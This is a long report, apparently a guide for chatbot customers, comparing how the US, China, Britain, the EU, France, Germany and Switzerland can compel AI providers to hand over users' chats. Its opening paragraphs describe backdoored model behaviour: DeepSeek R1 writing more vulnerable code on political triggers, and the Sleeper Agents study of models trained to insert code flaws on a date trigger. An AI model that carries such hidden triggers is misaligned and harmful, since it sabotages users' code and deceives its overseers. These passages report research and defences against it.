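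Political training may affect code as well. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek R1. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had done it on purpose.

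Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer in any country could plant such a trigger, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the right words.

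*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a way to scan open weights for triggers. The researchers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the full DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. For now, an organisation that runs Chinese weights can reduce the danger by blocking the model's internet access and reviewing its code before use. The same precautions make sense for American and European models.

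## What American law lets the government take

An AI service usually has an American company among its suppliers. The American government has four main ways to get the data that company handles. Police and prosecutors use the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act extended to data held abroad. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to make providers help with the surveillance of foreigners. The FBI can demand some account records with a national security letter. Intelligence agencies also collect data abroad by themselves under Executive Order 12333.

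The table gives short answers to the five questions for each power.

| | Stored Communications Act | Section 702 | National security letters | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can the state compel? | Companies that carry, store or process data for the public | The same companies, and others with access to communications or equipment | Communications companies | Nobody |
| Whose data? | Anyone's | Foreigners outside the United States | Anyone's, but only account records | Mainly foreigners abroad |
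| Who authorises it? | A judge, for content | A court approves yearly rules, and the agencies choose the targets | The FBI | The agencies, under rules the attorney general approves |
| Is it secret? | If a judge orders it | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| What remedy is there? | The provider can contest the order, and a defendant can contest the evidence | The provider can go to a secret court, and some foreigners can complain | The provider can demand a court review | Some foreigners can complain |

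### How police get a user's chats

Suppose FBI agents suspect a man in Lyon of defrauding American pensioners, and think he used an American chatbot to write his emails. They can get his name, payment details and session times with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval. For more detailed logs they need a court order, and to get one they have to give specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

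Agents need a warrant to read his chats. An agent sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and a judge, who hears only the government's side, decides whether there is probable cause, which roughly means a fair chance that the account contains evidence of a crime. The warrant must identify the account and describe what the agents are looking for. The agents then send it to the company, whose staff copy the data.

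A warrant of this kind covers only what the company has already stored. If the agents want his future chats as he types them, they need a wiretap order under a separate law. The judge must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed or would probably fail, and the order lasts no more than 30 days unless the judge renews it.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 does not mention chatbots. It covers services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot company seems to fit the second description well. If a court disagreed, customers would probably be worse off. They would lose the act's ban on companies voluntarily disclosing customers' content, which has exceptions such as emergencies, and investigators could still use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant.

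The act protects foreigners too. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied it to the Hotmail account of an Indian citizen imprisoned abroad and refused to let a company that was suing him obtain his emails from Microsoft.

However, a foreigner's right to insist on a warrant is less secure than an American's. The 1986 text still allows investigators to get some stored content with a subpoena or a lesser court order. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and large providers now demand a warrant for all content. But in 1990 the Supreme Court had decided that the amendment did not protect a Mexican man when American agents searched his homes in Mexico. The man in Lyon therefore benefits from the providers' practice of demanding a warrant, but he might not be able to enforce it.

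### What the CLOUD Act changed

Until 2018 it was unclear whether a US warrant could cover data stored abroad. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin, and an appeals court agreed with the company three years later. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question in the government's favour.

Under the CLOUD Act, a company can no longer refuse to comply with a warrant simply because the data is stored in another country, such as Ireland. Investigators still need the same evidence about the same account to get a warrant, and the Act did not give agencies a way to search foreign servers in bulk.

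### Contesting a warrant

A provider can refuse to comply and ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order, for example because it covers too many accounts. It can also object that disclosure would break foreign law. That objection matters most to a European customer, because EU privacy law restricts disclosures to foreign authorities.

The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for such conflicts, but few foreign customers benefit from it. The provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel the order. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The judge can cancel the order if disclosure would break that law and the interests of justice favour cancelling it. The judge considers factors such as how much each country has at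 stake and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

Chavez notes that Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. For a customer in France, the provider would have to rely on older case law, under which judges weigh the two countries' interests but often order disclosure anyway, as they did when the Bank of Nova Scotia tried to withhold its Caribbean records.

According to Chavez, the Justice Department's policy of seeking evidence from the data's owner before going to the provider dates to guidance from 2017. This gives lawyers for a business or public body a chance to object, but private users of a chatbot don't get the same treatment. The policy is also only guidance, and prosecutors can go straight to the provider if they think the customer would destroy evidence.

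### Gag orders

Agents with a warrant don't have to notify the customer. The provider can tell the customer unless a judge issues a gag order. The judge may do so if there is reason to believe that a warning would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation.

The act sets no maximum length for these orders. Microsoft sued the government in 2016 over orders, many of which had no end date. It dropped the case the next year after the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek orders lasting a year or less in most cases. Chavez reports that Google later challenged sealed orders for business customers' data in a federal appeals court, arguing that they violated its freedom of speech.

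The man in Lyon can contest the evidence in court if prosecutors charge him, but otherwise he may never find out that they read his chats.

### What the agreements with Britain and Australia do

Normally, American law prevents a provider from giving a customer's content directly to foreign police, who must instead ask the American authorities for help. The CLOUD Act allows the government to lift this restriction for countries that meet certain standards on privacy and the rule of law. British police investigating a serious crime can now send an order straight to an American chatbot company, but they may not use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

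For a British activist worried about British police, the agreement therefore removes much of the delay that once made an American provider attractive. American investigators may not use the agreement to target people in Britain, but this gives her limited protection because they can still serve an ordinary American warrant on an American company.

### Section 702, from certification to directive

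Intelligence agencies want information about foreign governments, armies and armed groups, much of it unrelated to crime. The original 1978 version of FISA generally required them to persuade a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad.

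The attorney general and the director of national intelligence begin the process by sending the court a certification and the procedures that agencies will follow when they choose targets, store what they collect and search it. The court reviews these documents but not a list of the people to be targeted. It can order corrections or approve the surveillance for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

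The agencies then choose the targets. An analyst must reasonably believe that the person is not American and is outside the United States, and must expect to obtain foreign intelligence. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American foreign affairs, so the target need not be suspected of wrongdoing. A trade official in Brussels or an engineer at a state-owned arms company could qualify. There are nearly 350,000 targets, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). The agencies track each one through identifiers such as email addresses, which many people also use to open chatbot accounts.

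Finally, the government sends the provider a directive, a secret order that compels it to help. A single directive can cover many targets while the certification lasts, and the government can add more without going back to the court.

The provider can ask the court to cancel or change the directive, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. Yahoo resisted in 2007, under a law that preceded Section 702. The government asked for fines starting at $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. The public learned only years later that the company was Yahoo. Targets have almost no chance to object. The government must tell a defendant if it plans to use the material in an American prosecution, but most foreigners abroad will never learn of the surveillance.

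### Does an AI company count as a provider?

The government can send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The term includes email and telephone companies, the storage and processing services that the Stored Communications Act covers, and any other communication service with access to messages while it carries or stores them.

In 2024 Congress extended the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that is, or may be, used to carry or store communications. It excluded a few kinds of business, such as hotels and restaurants. The FISA court had earlier ruled that a type of entity, which remains officially secret, fell outside the old definition, according to a coalition letter published by Free Press, an American advocacy group. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the case concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

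No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether a chatbot company is covered, but there are strong reasons to think it is. A company that processes prompts for the public and stores the results resembles the older category of processing services. Even if a court rejected that comparison, the company would still be covered under the 2024 wording because it has access to servers that carry and store users' messages.

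A prompt probably counts as a "communication" under American law. A company could argue that it doesn't, because no other person receives it, but the law defines an electronic communication as a transfer of writing, images, sounds or data, and does not require a human recipient. Many assistants also read and send their users' emails, which are communications by any definition.

Even if a developer won this argument, its customers might gain little protection, because the cloud company running its model is also a provider. If that company can read the prompts, the government can send it the directive instead.

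The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new category only for the type of company in the secret case. The promise came from the previous administration and is not in the statute. S. 3893, a Senate bill described by the Congressional Research Service, would narrow the definition, but Congress has not passed it.

### The law has lapsed, but the surveillance continues

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and has renewed the section several times. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to extend it for another three years, but the extension did not become law. The section was automatically repealed on 12 June.

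The lapse did not end the surveillance, because a transition rule keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until they expire. The FISA court reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, shortly before the lapse. The order is classified, so the publicly known end date for collection comes from lawmakers and others who follow the issue. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives that date as 17 March 2027.

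Providers would have little legal basis to stop cooperating after the repeal, according to the Congressional Research Service, although some commentators thought they might. The transition rule preserves providers' duty to obey a directive and their protection from lawsuits for obeying it, and the court can still punish a refusal.

It is less certain whether the government can send a directive to a company that had none on 12 June, which could matter to young AI firms. The rule preserves directives already "issued", but the government could argue that the court's authorisation also survives and allows new ones.

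The Trump administration wants Congress to restore Section 702 before January, when Democrats take control. In November, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law* reported that the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA had asked for renewal. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

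On 6 December, dozens of House members from both parties asked their leaders to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of end-of-year bills. In *Bipartisan Group Opposes Renewal of Warrantless Spying in End-of-Year Bills*, Prager (2026) described the attempt to include it as still under way on 8 December, so a customer choosing a provider now should assume that Section 702 surveillance will continue at least until March.

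Much of the debate in Congress is of little use to foreign customers. The main proposed reform would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications. If it passed, agencies could still collect and read a Brussels trade official's chats without a warrant.

Foreigners would gain more protection if Congress let the current authorisation expire. The agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect most private people and companies. It would protect governments less, because FISA counts every foreign government as a foreign power, friendly or not.

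The White House might also try to fill the gap. In June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted if necessary. Laperruque (2026), in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, saw their letter as an attempt to pressure lawmakers who wanted reforms. An order could direct the agencies to collect more abroad, but a president probably couldn't use one to force an American company to hand over chats unless a law authorized it.

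### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand from the FBI for account records. A senior FBI official signs it, and no judge has to approve it first. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying.

The letters cannot be used to get content. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2008 that the law on letters to communications companies covers a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls. A chatbot company that received a letter could hand over the name behind an account, but the FBI would need another power to read the chats. The company could also argue that the letters don't apply to it, because this law covers communication services and, unlike the Stored Communications Act, doesn't separately mention companies that store or process data.

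Disclosing even a customer's name can put them at risk. If an anonymous source uses a chatbot to prepare a leak, and the FBI already has the account's email address from someone else's phone, the name on the account may be enough to identify the source.

Most national security letters come with a gag order, which the FBI itself imposes by certifying that disclosure could cause harm, such as a threat to national security. Since 2015, a provider that objects can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag. The customer doesn't take part in this process. Providers may publish only broad ranges for the number of national security demands they receive, and only after a delay.

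### Collection without a provider's help

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets out what each intelligence agency may do and is the main legal basis for electronic spying outside the United States. It gives the agencies no power to compel a company to hand over data. Instead, they tap cables, break into computers or get data from foreign partners, and no court approves the targets.

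The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart had secretly copied data from the private cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The two companies had not encrypted all the traffic between their data centres, and they soon began to do so.

A customer who follows the advice to keep data out of America, for example by moving chats from Virginia to Frankfurt, may make that data easier for the NSA to intercept. The NSA usually has to follow FISA, which involves a court, to collect from a cable or a company on American soil, but it has more freedom abroad. Good encryption matters more for preventing this interception than where the server is.

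### Safeguards for foreigners

In October 2022 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits how American intelligence agencies may surveil people of any nationality. It covers surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, but not police warrants.

Under the order, surveillance must be necessary for a recognised intelligence priority and proportionate to it. The order lists legitimate objectives, such as understanding foreign militaries and preventing terrorism. It forbids agencies from using surveillance to suppress dissent or from stealing trade secrets to help American companies compete. The order therefore bars the NSA from passing a Munich chemicals firm's formulas to an American rival, but it doesn't rule out reading the firm's chats about exports to Iran.

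The order also lets people in the EU complain through their national data protection authority, which sends the complaint to Washington. They do not have to prove that anyone spied on them. An official in the office of the director of national intelligence investigates. If the person is dissatisfied, they can appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can order an agency to delete data. People in Britain and Switzerland can use the same procedure, but people in countries the US government hasn't approved, such as Brazil, cannot.

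Whatever the outcome, everyone who complains gets the same answer, which is that the review either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy. The agencies never confirm whether they had the person under surveillance.

Critics object most to how easily a president could remove these protections. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and can also add to the list of legitimate objectives and may keep the additions secret. The review court is part of the executive branch, and the attorney general appoints its judges. Chavez thinks the protections are right but wants Congress to write them into law, along with protection for the people who judge complaints. He cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's firing of a trade commissioner, as a warning about presidential control over such officials.

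A president would have a reason to hesitate before revoking the order, because it supports the arrangement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to America. Revoking it could disrupt business for American technology firms. But that deterrent is political, and the surveillance powers would remain.

### Is American access narrower than critics say?

Defenders of the American system are largely right that the CLOUD Act does not let officials browse foreign data at will, though Europeans often describe it that way. They point out that investigators need evidence of a crime, a specific account and a judge's approval, and that the provider can object before it hands anything over. Someone whose only worry is an ordinary police investigation has real protection under American law. However, a French customer's provider has a harder time raising a conflict with French law than a British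 customer's provider would have with British law.

They also defend Section 702 as a closely supervised programme aimed at particular people. The office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) circulated a CIA statement calling it the "most extensively overseen" American collection tool. In a fact sheet for colleagues, Himes wrote that the 2024 law contained more than 50 reforms and that the FBI followed the rules more than 99% of the time in both 2024 and 2025.

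Those figures are harder to apply to foreigners. Himes presented the reforms as protections for Americans, and the dispute over the FBI's record has mostly been about its searches for Americans' messages. An agency could follow every rule and still read a Belgian official's chats for years.

The record is also disputed. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee and a long-standing critic of the programme, told colleagues in April that a FISA court opinion from March had found major compliance problems. Baratta (2026) reported that by late September the administration had missed the legal deadline for declassifying an opinion of the court. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the problems affected foreigners, Americans or both.

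## What Chinese, British and European law lets governments take

A customer who leaves an American provider for a foreign one comes under another state's law. Users of DeepSeek's app come under Chinese law, users of Le Chat under French law, and users of Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, under Swiss law. British surveillance law also matters because it covers foreign companies with British customers. Asking the same five questions about each state shows that they can all demand much the same data and differ more in who can stop those demands.

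### China's duty to help

Three Chinese laws apply to almost any AI provider based in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law, from the same year, makes network operators give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when those agencies need data for the same purposes.

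The term "network operator" is broad. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in its guide *An In-Depth Examination of China's New Cybersecurity Law* (2017), expected the law to affect many industries besides technology and telecoms. Foreign firms operating in China must also comply. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws gave the government more grounds to access data that American firms hold in China, and might compel those firms' Chinese employees to help with intelligence work.

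The laws cover anyone's data and permit a wide range of purposes. A Lawfare analysis found that intelligence work under the 2017 law can serve almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. A chemicals company's formulas could therefore be a lawful target.

No judge has to approve a demand. The Data Security Law refers to "strict approval procedures", but government officials carry these out. People who think an intelligence agency has exceeded its powers can complain to the agency or its superiors. Courts are unlikely to help them, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 the country's most senior judge publicly told other judges to resist the idea of judicial independence.

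Recent amendments have added to these powers. In 2023 China revised its Counter-Espionage Law, which had focused on state secrets and intelligence, to cover any documents or data "related to national security interests". The American centre noted that the law does not define this phrase. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 kept the duty to assist, raised the maximum fines for security failures, added a provision on AI and made it easier to punish foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity.

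### Whether the duty follows data abroad

Suppose a Chinese AI company serves Europeans through a subsidiary in Singapore and keeps their chats in Ireland. Lawyers disagree about whether Chinese agencies could use Chinese law to demand the chats.

The National Intelligence Law does not explicitly limit the duty to help to China's territory. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling (2019) thought that "organisation" could conceivably mean a whole corporate group, including a Chinese parent's foreign subsidiaries. It added that everyone with Chinese nationality is a citizen under the constitution, and that international law lets states regulate their citizens' conduct abroad. On that reading, a Chinese citizen working as an engineer in Singapore would also have to help.

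The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun took the opposite view in a 2018 declaration, which the telecoms equipment maker Huawei submitted to the American telecoms regulator. The firm argued that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries outside China. China's foreign policy also supports a narrow reading. In 2020 the government proposed international rules that would bar states from obtaining data located in another country through companies without that country's permission.

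*The Spatial Expansion of China's Digital Sovereignty*, a book chapter, finds that earlier Chinese rules applied abroad only implicitly, while newer ones such as the Data Security Law do so explicitly. That law allows China to punish data processing abroad that harms its national security, but this power doesn't by itself settle whether a subsidiary in Singapore has to hand over chats.

Where data is stored probably matters less than who can open it. In 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, admitted that employees in China and the United States had improperly obtained data about American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. No state order was involved, but the case shows that staff in China could retrieve foreign users' data. If engineers in Beijing can open chats stored in Ireland, Chinese agencies can go to those engineers for them.

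### How far a Chinese company can refuse

Zhong Lun also argued that a company could refuse an unlawful demand. The intelligence law requires people to help "according to law" and tells agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that no Chinese institution would reliably stop a security agency that ignored these limits.

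Under the Data Security Law, a company that refuses to hand over data faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which a large AI developer could easily afford. But the intelligence law allows officials to detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work. According to the analysis on Lawfare, the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from merely failing to help, so an executive who refused would risk detention.

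DigiChina's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* warned early on against assuming the worst. It described a debate within China in which people concerned with Chinese companies' expansion abroad opposed heavy restrictions on data leaving the country. A Chinese AI company with many foreign customers has a similar reason to resist government demands that could drive them away, and officials have a reason to limit such demands. But that protection depends on the government's interests at the time. Clarke's argument seems stronger to us, because a customer needs to know what would happen in a serious dispute, in which a Chinese company would have no independent court to turn to.

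### British warrants and capability notices

British agencies can obtain a user's AI chats with a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister usually signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it. The act covers companies abroad that offer communications services to people in Britain. A prompt almost certainly counts as a communication, because the act's definition includes signals between "a person and a thing".

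Because a warrant is of little use if the company can't read the data, the act lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to make sure it can comply with future warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it applied itself. The home secretary must consult the company first, and a judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The agencies still need a warrant before they can read anyone's data.

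The company can ask for a review, but under a 2024 amendment to the act it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the government's access. It must also keep the notice secret. Privacy International, a campaign group contesting the system in court, calls the rules on notices "highly secretive" in *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

### The dispute over Apple's encrypted backups

Apple normally holds the encryption keys to its customers' iCloud phone backups and can open a backup when it receives a valid order. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the backup even if a court tells it to.

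In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a secret encryption notice. The next month, after the Washington Post revealed the notice, Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature in Britain. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that this seems to have been how Apple complied, although the details of the notice remain secret.

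The notice apparently covered all iCloud data, including data without the extra encryption, according to a court document that Computer Weekly reported on. A later Computer Weekly report, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, adds that the document referred to customers anywhere in the world. But the document was based on "assumed facts", which let the court decide legal questions without confirming secrets.

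American politicians objected, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The Home Office issued a new order in September, according to the Financial Times. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* reports that the order applied only to British users.

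Apple had challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026. The government wanted to keep refusing to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled against the government and confirmed that Apple had received one. They found that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't find out elsewhere.

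The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep its years-old ability to help the police, and that officials never have direct access to a company's systems.

So far, pressure from Washington seems to have done more than the court to limit the notice. The secrecy also affected American politics. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

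Most chatbot companies can already read their users' chats, so the government can usually get them with a warrant. A capability notice would matter more to a company that wanted to build a service like Confer, where the company can't read chats, because the government could order it to keep a way to read them. No notice to an AI company has been made public, but the secrecy rules mean one could exist.

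British agencies can also intercept communications in bulk under warrants aimed at people overseas. Foreigners may complain to the tribunal, though their legal position was unclear until 2023. That year, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain owed privacy rights to two people abroad whose messages its agencies might have intercepted.

### European orders that cross borders

Police in one EU country used to need another country's help to get data from a company there. Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let them send an order straight to the company's office or legal representative in the other country, wherever the company stores the data. The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark.

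The regulation covers companies that offer services in the EU, including foreign ones with many users there. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, includes services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot that keeps a history of conversations probably qualifies, though a company selling a business service with zero data retention has a stronger argument that its service doesn't. Orders cover only data that already exists when the company receives them, so police can't use them to collect future conversations.

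The procedure for content works as follows.

1. A judge approves the order. The suspected offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, or belong to a list that includes terrorism and certain online crimes. For a name or billing details, a prosecutor's approval is enough and any offence will do.
2. The police send the company a certificate that summarises the order. They usually also have to notify the authorities in the country where the company's office or representative is.
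3. Those authorities have ten days to object, for example because the order would violate press freedom or another fundamental right.
4. If they don't object, the company sends the data directly to the police. In an emergency it has only eight hours.

Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) point out in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* that the company doesn't see the order itself and may not be able to spot its flaws. A company that refuses without a valid reason can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

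The authority that issued the order has to inform the person concerned, but it can delay or omit this to protect the investigation. The person can then challenge the order in a court in the country that issued it.

The duty to notify the other country has an exception. Suppose police in an EU country with a poor record on press freedom want a local journalist's ChatGPT history, which OpenAI Ireland holds. If the police reasonably believe she lives in their country and committed the offence there, they don't have to notify the Irish authorities. OpenAI can warn both sides that the order may conflict with Irish protections for the press. But Ireland could block the order only if OpenAI refused to comply and the police asked Ireland to enforce it.

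A provider elsewhere in the EU therefore protects that journalist less than it did before August. Her main safeguard is now a judge in her own country. Choosing a provider outside the EU doesn't necessarily help, because the regulation also covers foreign companies that serve EU users.

If a public body keeps data with an outside provider, only authorities in its own country can use these orders to get it. The law also limits orders for data that providers store for lawyers and others bound by professional secrecy. Under the law, police should normally approach a business before its cloud supplier. American prosecutors do the same, but under Justice Department policy rather than law.

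An order to hand over content can conflict with the American ban on giving it to foreign police. A company can object on that ground within ten days, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs the two countries' interests. The EU and the United States are negotiating an agreement that could remove the conflict.

Not every country was ready in August. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* counted eleven member states that had passed the necessary national laws, including Germany and Ireland. France had neither a law nor a public draft. The European Commission considered it risky for countries to issue orders before naming their competent authorities. Ireland's readiness matters most because many American technology companies have their European offices there.

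One country can also pass evidence it has collected to another. The EU's top court heard a case in which Berlin prosecutors sought messages that French police had taken from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service. *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (2023) advised the court on the rules for requesting evidence that another member state already has. In 2024 the court ruled that a prosecutor could make such a request without a judge's approval if national law would allow the same transfer within the prosecutor's own country.

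### French and German spying abroad

The e-Evidence Regulation covers only criminal cases. Each member state runs its own intelligence services, under national law.

In France, the prime minister can authorise surveillance of communications that people send or receive abroad. An authorisation can cover a person, an organisation or a whole geographic area. A commission that includes judges and members of parliament gives an opinion on requests to examine the material. Agencies can also require telecoms and hosting companies in France to hand over connection data, and an AI company that stores users' chats might count as a hosting company.

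French law lists the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests among the permitted reasons for surveillance, while Executive Order 14086 forbids American agencies from stealing trade secrets to help American companies. The French wording doesn't prove that France steals secrets for its firms, but a French provider could still be a risk for a German company bidding against a French rival.

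A foreigner who suspects French surveillance can ask the commission to check. The commission confirms that it has checked but doesn't say whether it found anything. Only the commission can take a case about foreign surveillance to court.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, can search foreign communications in bulk and require telecoms companies in Germany to help. It collects some of them at DE-CIX, a large internet exchange in Frankfurt, whose operator sued to stop this but lost in 2018. Encryption protects most prompts that pass through the exchange, but it doesn't hide who is communicating with which service.

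German courts have given foreigners more protection from surveillance than most other courts have. In 2020 the Constitutional Court decided a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreign. It ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications also applies to foreigners abroad, and that the law on surveillance by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was unconstitutional. Parliament then passed a new law, which has been in force since 2022. It requires a council of former senior judges and prosecutors to review the legality of surveillance before it starts, and sets special rules for journalists, lawyers and EU citizens.

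The BND still works in secret, and foreigners generally don't learn that it has read their messages. German media reported in December 2025 that a government draft law would let the agency store the content of communications for months and hack foreign technology companies that refuse to cooperate. Anyone relying on the 2022 safeguards should check whether they are still in force.

### Is Switzerland still a haven?

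Switzerland's reputation for privacy comes partly from a rule against helping foreign police directly. A company there that gives customer data to foreign police without permission may commit a crime under Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code. Foreign police normally have to go through the Swiss authorities, who apply Swiss law before they order a company to help.

When foreign police have to go through the Swiss authorities, a second state reviews their request, but it may still approve it. In 2021 Proton recorded a French climate activist's IP address after French police asked for help through official channels and the Swiss authorities ordered it to. The contents of the activist's emails stayed encrypted.

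The rule against direct help has weakened. Since 28 October, Swiss companies have been able to apply for a permit, valid for up to two years, to send data directly to police in the EU (Steiger, 2026, *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben*). Companies had asked for a solution because those with EU customers risked breaking Swiss law if they obeyed an e-Evidence order and EU law if they refused. For the man in Lyon, a Swiss provider with a permit may offer little more protection from French police than an Irish one.

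Swiss law has placed few surveillance duties on services such as encrypted email and chat, which run over someone else's internet connection. In January 2025 the government proposed an ordinance that would extend those duties. CyberInsider's *Swiss surveillance ordinance sparks backlash from privacy tech firms* (2025) reports that services with more than 5,000 users would have had to identify their users, and providers would have had to decrypt content whenever they held a key.

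Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, compared the rules to Russia's and threatened to leave. TechRadar's *A war against online anonymity* also reports that Infomaniak, a rival Swiss cloud company, opposed the draft too but criticised Proton for defending total anonymity online.

Proton partly carried out its threat in July 2025, when it launched its chatbot, Lumo. Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025) reports that the company kept Lumo's servers out of Switzerland because of the proposed rules. It chose Germany, with plans for Norway, and said most of its other equipment would follow.

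As in the Frankfurt example, moving the servers gave Germany power over them without ending Switzerland's power over the company. But the move would make it easier for Proton to leave Switzerland altogether, and it puts pressure on the Swiss government. Both countries' laws still matter to a customer choosing Lumo today.

The Swiss parliament has since told the government to rewrite the ordinance. The government will first commission an independent study of its effects and then hold another consultation. TechRadar's *Switzerland will revise proposed law change after backlash from tech industry* quotes a critic of the draft who expected a delay of at least two years. The plan was still pending in September 2026, when the industry association Swico warned in ICTjournal's *OSCPT* (2026) that it threatened trust in Switzerland as a place for digital business.

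Swiss intelligence agencies also search radio and cable traffic. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025) reports that a federal court found that this surveillance breaches fundamental rights and gave the state five years to fix it. Diemer's *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst* (2026) reports that less than a year later both houses of parliament had supported in principle giving the intelligence service more powers.

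Switzerland still has independent courts and a privacy industry with political influence. But it cooperates closely with EU police, and its laws may become stricter. Someone who picks a Swiss provider mainly to avoid European police will probably be disappointed.

### Are all states as bad as each other?

All the states discussed here can make companies hand over data and can keep at least some of their surveillance secret. Foreigners also have trouble using the remedies, because they rarely know that anyone has read their chats. These facts give considerable support to the common argument that the choice of jurisdiction is pointless because every government spies.

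The argument fails when someone challenges a government's power in court. A German court struck down the rules on the BND after foreign journalists complained, and a Swiss court ordered changes to cable surveillance. In Britain, Apple and campaigners forced the government to admit to a secret notice. A Chinese company or its customers could not expect an independent court to hear a similar case against the Ministry of State Security.

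These victories come slowly and are often partial. Britain's notice may still be found lawful, and the Swiss surveillance can continue while the government fixes it. Published rules help even without a court case. A lawyer can work out from the British act who must approve a warrant, while much of the Chinese approval process is invisible from outside.

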